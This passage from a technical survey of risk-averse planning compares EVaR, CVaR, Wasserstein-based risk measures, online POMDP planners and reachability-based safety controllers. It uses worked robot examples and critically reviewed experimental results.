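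These results do not rule out other algorithms. A planner can add information to the state, nest the risk measure over steps, or improve the policy directly by gradient descent. But some versions of the problem probably have no efficient algorithm. For example, finding the policy with the best VaR over models is NP-hard.

### Disasters with zero probability

A KL ball around the model P contains no distribution Q that gives positive probability to an event with zero probability under P. The divergence includes the ratio Q/P, which is infinite where Q is positive and P is zero. The exponential formula leads to the same conclusion, because an outcome with zero probability under P adds nothing to E[exp(βC)], whatever its cost.

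Suppose the delivery robot's model is built from a log with no crashes, in which 91% of runs have a cost of 0 and the other 9% have a cost of 10. The EVaR at α = 5% is 10, and it would still be 10 if a crash had a cost of a million. Reducing α doesn't help. It lets the adversary move further from the model's probabilities, but the adversary still can't make a crash possible when the model gives it zero probability.

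Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, regard this as a decisive weakness for safety, because an agent's model may drop rare disasters just as the agent becomes confident. They replace the KL ball with a ball in Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving some probability from one outcome to another takes effort equal to the amount moved times the distance between the outcomes. Their measure, called WEVaR, is

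WEVaR_ε(C) = max over Q of E_Q(C), subject to W(Q, P) ≤ ε.

WEVaR is coherent, and for small ε it equals the expected cost plus ε times the steepest rise in cost per unit of distance. For the robot with no recorded crash, suppose that all outcomes are a distance of 1 apart and ε is 0.05. The adversary can then move 5% of the runs from no incident to a crash, and WEVaR is 0.9 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.9. If a crash costs 1,000, WEVaR rises to 50.9, while EVaR remains at 10.

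In a numerical check, Ganguly and Křetínský raised the loss of a zero-probability disaster from 50 to 1,000. EVaR did not change, which follows from its definition. WEVaR rose by 807.5, or 85% of the increase in loss, so the adversary must have given the disaster an average probability of about 85%. A smaller radius would have produced a smaller increase.

They also prove that WEVaR with radius D√(½ ln(1/α)) is at least as high as EVaR, where D is the largest distance between two outcomes. This radius exceeds D when α is below about 13.5%, which includes the usual tail levels. A radius of D already lets the adversary move all the probability to the worst outcome, so at these levels the theorem shows only that EVaR is no higher than the worst case.

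Despite its name, WEVaR is closer to CVaR than to EVaR in the simplest case. The companion paper by Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, shows that if there are only two outcomes and the bad one has probability q, the Wasserstein worst case with radius ε equals CVaR at the tail level q/(q + ε/D). For example, if q = 1% and ε = 0.19D, the worst case equals CVaR at 5%.

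### Letting the radius shrink as the agent learns

A fixed radius keeps an agent equally cautious however much it has learned. Ganguly and Křetínský therefore tie the radius to the agent's uncertainty. The environment has a hidden type z, such as calm or stormy weather, and the agent holds a belief b(z) about it, which it updates after each observation. The agent plans with the average model under that belief, surrounded by a Wasserstein ball of radius

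ε(b) = κH(b), where H(b) = −Σ b(z) ln b(z).

H is the entropy of the belief, which is highest when all types are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. The constant κ sets how sensitive the radius is to H. As evidence accumulates, the ball shrinks and the agent moves from worst-case planning towards maximising ordinary expected reward. The resulting plan's value is at least that of a plan that always uses the largest radius, and at most the average value an agent could achieve if it knew the type.

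Their main example is a bridge that is either benign or dangerous. Sprinting costs 1 and reaches the goal, worth 100, if the bridge is benign, but ends in a fall, worth −1,000, if it is dangerous. Crawling costs 20 and always reaches the goal. Let p be the agent's confidence that the bridge is benign. As long as the adversary has probability left to move, the robust values with a distance of 1 between goal and fall are

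sprint: −1,001 + 1,100(p − κH),

crawl: 80 − 1,100κH.

The agent switches from crawling to sprinting when the two are equal, at p = 1,081/1,100, or about 98.3%.

The term κH cancels, so the switch happens at the same confidence for any κ. Ganguly and Křetínský point this out and attribute it to the symmetry of the example. The switch happens at that confidence even at κ = 0, where the agent only maximises expected reward, so the agent's caution comes from the large penalty for falling and not from the Wasserstein ball.

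Another problem is that the Wasserstein ball, while restoring disasters that the model has wrongly excluded, also adds impossible ones. Crawling never leads to a fall on either type of bridge, but at p = 50% and κ = 1 the adversary gives a crawling agent a 69% chance of falling, which makes the value of crawling −682. A KL ball would have left it at its correct value of 80.

The shrinking radius brings back part of the original weakness, because entropy measures uncertainty only among the types on the agent's list. If the agent becomes certain of the wrong type, or if the real hazard belongs to no listed type, the radius falls to zero and the ball contains only the agent's model. A disaster with zero probability in that model again has no effect.

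The evidence so far consists of small computed examples. The largest is a simulated drone that crosses a canyon in uncertain wind, over 4,000 episodes. The Wasserstein planner was about as safe as one that always planned for the worst case, and it collected more reward. But an ordinary Bayesian planner, which maximises expected reward under its belief, was nearly as cautious. Ganguly and Křetínský expect a larger benefit when the agent's belief is badly calibrated, but did not test this.

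### Keeping every hazard possible

The objection applies to EVaR and every other law-invariant risk measure, including CVaR and the worst case over outcomes with positive probability. These measures depend only on the cost distribution, which doesn't change when we change the cost of an event that has zero probability in the model. In CVaR's case, the adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero.

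One remedy is to correct the model and keep EVaR. A Bayesian prior or smoothing, which adds a few imaginary observations to the log, can give every known hazard a positive probability. If the log has 1,000 runs without a crash, adding one imaginary crash gives a probability of about 0.1%. The robot's EVaR at 5% then rises from 10 to about 54, while its CVaR rises only to 11.8. RASR can use such a prior directly, because the average model includes every hazard with positive probability in the posterior.

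EVaR suits this remedy because it is not very sensitive to the exact probability assumed for a crash. If the engineer instead assumes a rate a thousand times lower, one crash in a million runs, EVaR only halves, to about 27. The assumption can still matter, because with a limit of 30 the robot passes only under the lower rate, and the engineer cannot tell from the log which rate is right.

Using a Wasserstein ball requires deciding how far apart outcomes are. In the robot example, increasing the distance between a crash and the other outcomes from 1 to 10 reduces WEVaR from 5.9 to 1.4 at the same radius. An engineer may find distance easier to specify than a probability when it has a physical meaning, as with a drone two metres from a cliff, but there is no obvious distance between a parcel delivered on time and a collision with a visitor.

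Total variation distance avoids this choice by treating all outcomes as equally far apart. In a cliff example with a radius of 0.25, Ganguly and Křetínský found that the adversary could raise the probability of a fall from 0 to 0.25 under total variation and to 0.40 under Wasserstein distance, but could not raise it under KL divergence. The radii are in different units, so these figures do not show whether the total variation ball or the Wasserstein ball is safer.

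All these remedies require someone to identify the hazard first. If the robot's state space does not include falling down a lift shaft, the engineer cannot assign that fall a probability or a distance.

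## How do the approaches compare on control tasks?

On small planning problems, a planner for static EVaR usually matches or beats the alternatives, even when performance is measured by CVaR. The evidence from robot navigation is weaker. Most experiments there use the same tail level for EVaR and CVaR, which makes the EVaR planner at least as cautious from the start, and the papers rarely report how much the extra caution lowers average performance.

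### Five small planning problems

Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh tested their EVaR planner for discounted problems against six others. The five test problems were repairing a machine, gambling to turn a capital of 7 into 10, ordering stock for each of two shops, and the river-swimming task. They set the tail level to 10% for every planner that has one. For the two ERM planners they set β to 0.5, an arbitrary choice because no general rule converts a tail level into a β. They simulated each policy 100,000 times. The table shows CVaR, the average reward in the worst 10% of runs, so higher values are better.

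| Planner | Machine | Gambler | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | River-swim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static EVaR | −4.62 | 7.87 | 76.6 | 195 | 382 |
| CVaR, with the tail level in the state | −4.83 | 8.27 | 55.1 | 82 | 101 |
| Expected reward only | −4.56 | 5.47 | 52.3 | 193 | 379 |
| ERM | −4.58 | 7.64 | 56.0 | 182 | 217 |
| Nested EVaR | −10.00 | 7.12 | 0.0 | 169 | 217 |
| Nested ERM | −10.00 | 7.27 | 28.3 | 153 | 217 |
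| Nested CVaR | −10.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 135 | 217 |

The nested planners did badly because they reapply their risk measure at each of 100 or more steps. On the machine problem, all three earned −10 in every run, while the risk-neutral planner averaged about −1. In the first shop, nested CVaR and nested EVaR earned nothing, which is what a shop that starts empty and never orders would earn. On river-swim, they earned a guaranteed 217, which is less than the 382 the EVaR planner earned in its worst tenth of runs and far below its average of 873.

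With a guessed β, the ERM planner came close to the EVaR planner on the machine and gambler problems, but the same β made it overcautious on river-swim, where its result was 217.

Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh conclude that their planner outperforms the others on CVaR and VaR as well as on EVaR, which is broadly right but does not hold on every problem. Of the seven planners compared here, theirs had the highest EVaR on four problems and the highest CVaR on three. On the gambler problem, its VaR was 10.8, well below the risk-neutral planner's 12.6. On the machine problem, the risk-neutral planner scored slightly higher even on EVaR (−6.53 compared with −6.73), though the difference is well within the EVaR planner's tolerance of 2.

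Only two of the five problems involve a real trade-off between average reward and the tail. In the first shop, the EVaR planner's average reward was 11% lower than the risk-neutral planner's, and its CVaR was 46% higher. For the gambler, its average reward was 16% lower and its CVaR was 44% higher. On the other three problems, the two planners had almost the same average and tail, so we can learn little from those problems about the value of risk aversion.

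### Why an easier objective can give a better tail

By definition, no policy has a higher CVaR than the CVaR-optimal one, so the CVaR planner must have failed to find that policy on the four problems where another planner had a higher CVaR. On river-swim and in the second shop, even the planner that ignores risk had a much higher CVaR than the CVaR planner.

A planner can fall short of the best possible CVaR because it optimises a different measure or because it optimises CVaR badly. The EVaR planner optimises a different measure, which reduced CVaR by at least 0.4 for the gambler. It has little optimisation error, because each ERM problem has an exact solution and only the grid of β values adds error. The CVaR planner's only loss is from optimisation error, but in the second shop that loss was at least 113, when a CVaR of at least 195 was possible.

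Using EVaR in place of CVaR also guarantees a minimum CVaR. For rewards, EVaR is never above CVaR, so a policy with an EVaR of 189 has a CVaR of at least 189. A planner that optimizes EVaR well can therefore reach a better CVaR than one that optimizes CVaR itself poorly.

The CVaR planner has two faults. It stores values for a limited number of tail levels, which Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh chose so that planning took at most about ten minutes. It also swaps a minimum and a maximum incorrectly, the error described earlier. Hau and colleagues mention this second fault, but they also write that the method is optimal if the grid of tail levels is fine enough, which their counterexample rules out.

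The comparison leaves out Bäuerle and Ott's exact CVaR planner, which tracks accumulated cost. Running it on problems this small could have shown how far the EVaR policy's CVaR is from the optimum. The results are good evidence for the EVaR algorithm, but they do not show that EVaR is a better target than CVaR.

### Steering around a moving obstacle

Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk*, use EVaR to constrain a robot's path. At each time step, their receding-horizon controller plans K steps ahead, applies only the first control, and plans again from the new position. The objective is the sum of control effort and a penalty of 1 for every step before the robot reaches its target.

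The constraint limits how far the robot may be inside an obstacle. Suppose an obstacle has J possible positions with known probabilities pⱼ, and let hⱼ be the robot's depth inside the obstacle in position j, or zero if it is outside. For each obstacle and each planned step, EVaR of the depth must be at most ε. By the dual formula, this EVaR is

max over q of Σ qⱼhⱼ, subject to Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) ≤ ln(1/α),

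where q is a probability distribution over the positions. The condition qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) ≤ δⱼ describes an exponential cone, a convex set that standard solvers can handle. Duality turns the maximum over q into a minimum over new variables, and the controller optimises these together with the path. This is valid because the minimum is on the smaller side of "at most ε", so one suitable choice of the new variables is enough. The nested programs of Ahmadi and colleagues had the minimum on the wrong side.

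The area outside an obstacle is not convex, so a convex solver alone cannot find the path. The robot is outside a rectangle if it is beyond at least one of the four sides. The controller represents each side by a yes-or-no variable, so one rectangle with two possible positions needs eight variables per planned step. Such problems can take very long to solve in the worst case, and Dixit and colleagues give no solving times.

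Their program needs two corrections as printed. It calculates the divergence budget from the confidence level instead of the tail level, and it uses a single depth variable for all positions of an obstacle. Sharing one depth variable would make the limit a worst-case limit at every α. The collision rates in their experiment vary with α, so the code they ran probably differed from the printed program.

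Dixit and colleagues also prove that if the controller finds a plan at the start, it can find one at every later step. To show this, they take the rest of the old plan and add a final step with no control. The planned cost then falls by at least 1 per step until the robot arrives, so the robot arrives in finite time. This argument assumes that the forecast of the obstacle's position stays the same. If the robot sees the obstacle move and updates the probabilities, the old plan may break the new limit.

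In the main experiment, one obstacle had a 75% chance of being in one position and a 25% chance of being in another, and ε was 0.04. Each planner made 100 simulated runs at each tail level. The last two columns of the table, derived from the definitions of the two measures, show the greatest depth that each limit allows if the path enters only the less likely position.

| Tail level | EVaR: collisions | CVaR: collisions | EVaR: depth allowed | CVaR: depth allowed |
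|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 7% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 30% | 0% | 17% | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 6% | 17% | 0.049 | 0.080 |
| 70% | 3% | 14% | 0.061 | 0.112 |
| 90% | 66% | 74% | 0.087 | 0.144 |

EVaR had fewer collisions than CVaR at every tail level, but the risk measure cannot explain the whole difference. Both positions have a probability above 10%, so at a tail level of 10% EVaR and CVaR both equal the greater of the two depths. The two planners then had the same constraint, yet the CVaR planner collided in 7 runs and the EVaR planner in none. EVaR at 50% and CVaR at 30% are also almost equally strict, but their collision rates were 6% and 17%. Some of the gap may come from the random starting points or from the solver, which finds only locally optimal plans.

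Limiting depth also does not limit the probability of a collision. A path that is 0.04 inside the obstacle in both positions is certain to collide, but it meets the limit at every tail level. The collision count uses only the robot's position at each time step, so it does not include paths that cut a corner of the obstacle between two steps.

As in the rover experiment, the trade-off involved in choosing the safer paths is unknown, because Dixit and colleagues report neither path cost nor clearance. Their second example, a simulated quadcopter that follows waypoints past a moving box, includes no comparison. It shows that the method extends to three dimensions, and they note that the framework works with any coherent risk measure.

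### Planning without seeing the full state

Many robots cannot observe their exact state. The standard model for this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent acts on a belief about its state. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, adapt three online POMDP planners to nested CVaR. An online planner searches for the agent's next action during the run instead of computing a whole policy beforehand.

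Two of the planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and spends most of its time on promising actions. A standard search keeps a running average for each action. CVaR depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, so these planners recalculate it from all the beliefs the search has reached after that action. The usual rule for trying neglected actions relies on a bound for averages, so they replace it with a rule derived from a bound on the error of estimated nested CVaR.

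The tests used a tail level of 10%, four seconds of planning per step and 200 runs per planner. LaserTag is a pursuit game with noisy range sensors. In LightDark, a robot must reach a goal, and its position affects how well it can locate itself. The table gives nested CVaR of cost, so lower is better.

| Search method | Version | LaserTag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | risk-neutral | 15.1 | 25.7 |
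| POMCPOW | nested CVaR | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| PFT-DPW | risk-neutral | 26.0 | 37.7 |
| PFT-DPW | nested CVaR | 16.3 | 18.5 |

The reductions range from 17% to 51% and are large compared with the confidence intervals. However, the new planners were compared only with planners that ignore risk, and the score was the quantity that the new planners minimise. The table does not report average cost. The score is also an imprecise measure of the tail, because Pariente and Indelman estimated it from five sampled beliefs at each step, over three steps. At a tail level of 10%, the estimated CVaR of five values is the highest of them.

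The theoretical guarantee is much too loose for these settings. The estimate is guaranteed to approach the true nested CVaR as the number of samples grows, but each additional step multiplies the error bound by about 1/α. For three undiscounted steps, five samples and 95% confidence, the bound on underestimation is more than 1,000 times the range of a single step's cost. Reducing it to that range would take about 29 million samples at each belief.

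*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) avoids this growth by applying CVaR to the immediate cost at each step instead. The planner takes the CVaR of that cost over the states in its belief and minimises the expected sum of these values. Suppose the delivery robot believes there is a 95% chance that it is in a corridor and a 5% chance that it is next to a staircase, where driving on would cost 100. The expected cost of driving on is 5, but its CVaR at 10% is 50, so the robot has a much stronger reason to stop and look.

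This changes only the cost function, so any existing POMDP planner can use it. The error from sampling future beliefs no longer depends on α. Representing a belief by a finite set of sampled states adds an error with a factor of 1/α, but this factor does not multiply from step to step.

The method accounts for risk from uncertainty about the robot's current state, but not for risk from random future events. If the robot always knows its exact state, there is no spread of costs within its belief, so the planner minimises ordinary expected cost. If the delivery robot had perfect sensors, the planner would treat a 1% chance of a future crash exactly as a risk-neutral planner does.

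A limit on whole runs requires static CVaR. Pariente and Indelman's framework for comparing CVaR with chance constraints uses this measure to evaluate given policies, and it saves time by replacing a detailed sensor model with a simple one. The resulting error is easy to bound in principle. Suppose the simple model gives the delivery robot's cost distribution, with cumulative probabilities that may be wrong by up to 1 percentage point. In the worst case, another 1% of runs have the highest cost, 100. The worst 5% then consist of that 1% and the worst 4% under the simple model, which average 32.5. The true CVaR is therefore at most (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 32.5) / 0.05 = 46, compared with 28 if the simple model is exact.

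On three simulated tasks, using the simple model made the calculation about 21, 9 and 8 times faster, and the bounds correctly separated a safe sequence of actions from a dangerous one. For a trained neural-network policy, the calculation was about five times faster. But the estimated errors in probability over these sequences were between 0.20 and 0.53. With errors this large, the bounds at a tail level of 10% depend only on the most extreme costs in the sample.

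None of these planners uses EVaR. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* covers nested EVaR under partial observation, but it computes a controller with a small fixed memory instead of searching during the run. An online planner for static EVaR looks possible if, as in these planners, each step's cost is an average over the belief. With β fixed, the search would estimate E[exp(βC)], an ordinary average it can update after every simulated run. Rare crashes dominate this average, which causes the same difficulty as in learning from samples. The planner would also have to search over β.

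### Forbidding unsafe states outright

Some controllers need no tail level because they keep the system out of unsafe states altogether. One way to design them is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) review in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. Let h(s) be zero in acceptable states and positive in failure states. The method computes V(s), the highest value of h that the system will reach from s if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as harmful as possible. In discrete time,

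V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of max over d of V(s′) },

where d is the disturbance and s′ the state that follows. The safe set consists of all states with V(s) = 0. From any of them, the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbances do within their limits.

Braking is a simple case. If the delivery robot drives at 2 metres per second and its brakes always slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second, it needs at most 2 metres to stop, so it is safe if the nearest wall is at least that far away. If the floor may be wet and the guaranteed deceleration is halved, the safe distance is 4 metres. If the floor may be so icy that the brakes have no effect, no distance is enough and the robot is safe only when it stands still.

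The calculation needs a model of the system and a table with an entry for every combination of state-variable values. With 30 values per variable, the table has 729 million entries for a system with 6 variables and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for Dixit and colleagues' quadcopter, which has 12. According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used the standard method on systems with at most 6 variables.

Neural networks can learn an approximate V for much larger systems, including one with a 112-dimensional state based on lidar, a laser range sensor. The approximation weakens the guarantee, because an error in the network can make an unsafe state look safe. Many of the learned methods also assume no disturbances. Among the survey's main methods that allow for harmful disturbances, the largest example has 10 dimensions.

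A control barrier function can avoid the large table. This is a function B(s) that is at least zero only in states the engineer accepts as safe, together with the rule that every action must satisfy

B(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) B(s)

for all possible disturbances, with κ between 0 and 1. If B starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. In the braking example, B can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. A learned policy can then choose any action it likes, and a filter replaces the action only if it breaks the rule. The hard part is to find a B for which some action always satisfies the rule. Risk measures can enter here too: Dixit and colleagues cite a version that uses CVaR, with an application to a two-legged robot.

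A hard constraint is available only if the disturbances have a known limit and the system starts in a safe state. Often an engineer has to choose the limit. Suppose a drone can withstand gusts up to a certain strength, and each second carries an independent 0.01% chance of a stronger gust. About 9.5% of 1,000-second flights will meet a stronger gust, and the guarantee does not cover those flights. The hard constraint has then become a chance constraint with a failure probability of at most about 9.5%.

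Planning for the worst case can also be too cautious. If people may step out of any doorway at any moment, a delivery robot that must never touch anyone has to crawl past every door. Ganai and colleagues say that researchers are actively studying how to use probabilities to relax such worst-case assumptions without losing useful guarantees.

### A comparison at equal average performance

None of these experiments tunes the methods to the same average performance before comparing their tails. In the gambler problem, however, five of the planners happened to have similar average rewards, between 14.2 and 14.6.

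| Planner | Average reward | CVaR at 10% | EVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, with the tail level in the state | 14.55 | 8.27 | 3.64 |
| Static EVaR | 14.30 | 7.87 | 5.34 |
| ERM | 14.20 | 7.64 | 5.19 |
| Nested ERM | 14.60 | 7.27 | 4.76 |
| Nested EVaR | 14.60 | 7.12 | 4.61 |

The CVaR and EVaR planners each score best on their own risk measure. Both beat the nested planners on CVaR, with nearly the same average. But the CVaR planner has the worst EVaR of the five, which suggests that its very worst runs were worse than those of the other planners.

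A proper test would use tasks where the average and the tail conflict, such as the gambler and the first shop. For each method, the experimenter would try many settings of α, β or the failure limit and keep the one that reaches a target average, such as 95% of what the risk-neutral planner earns. The test should include the exact CVaR planner, so that CVaR is not judged by a poor algorithm.

The choice of score matters as much as the tuning. If a planner solves its own problem exactly, no other planner can beat it on the risk measure and tail level it optimises, so scoring by EVaR or CVaR favours the planner built on that measure. The frequency and severity of crashes in fresh runs would be a more neutral score, but comparing methods this way takes far more than the 100 runs per setting in the navigation experiments. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates of 1% and 0.5%,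 at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 4,700 runs of each method.
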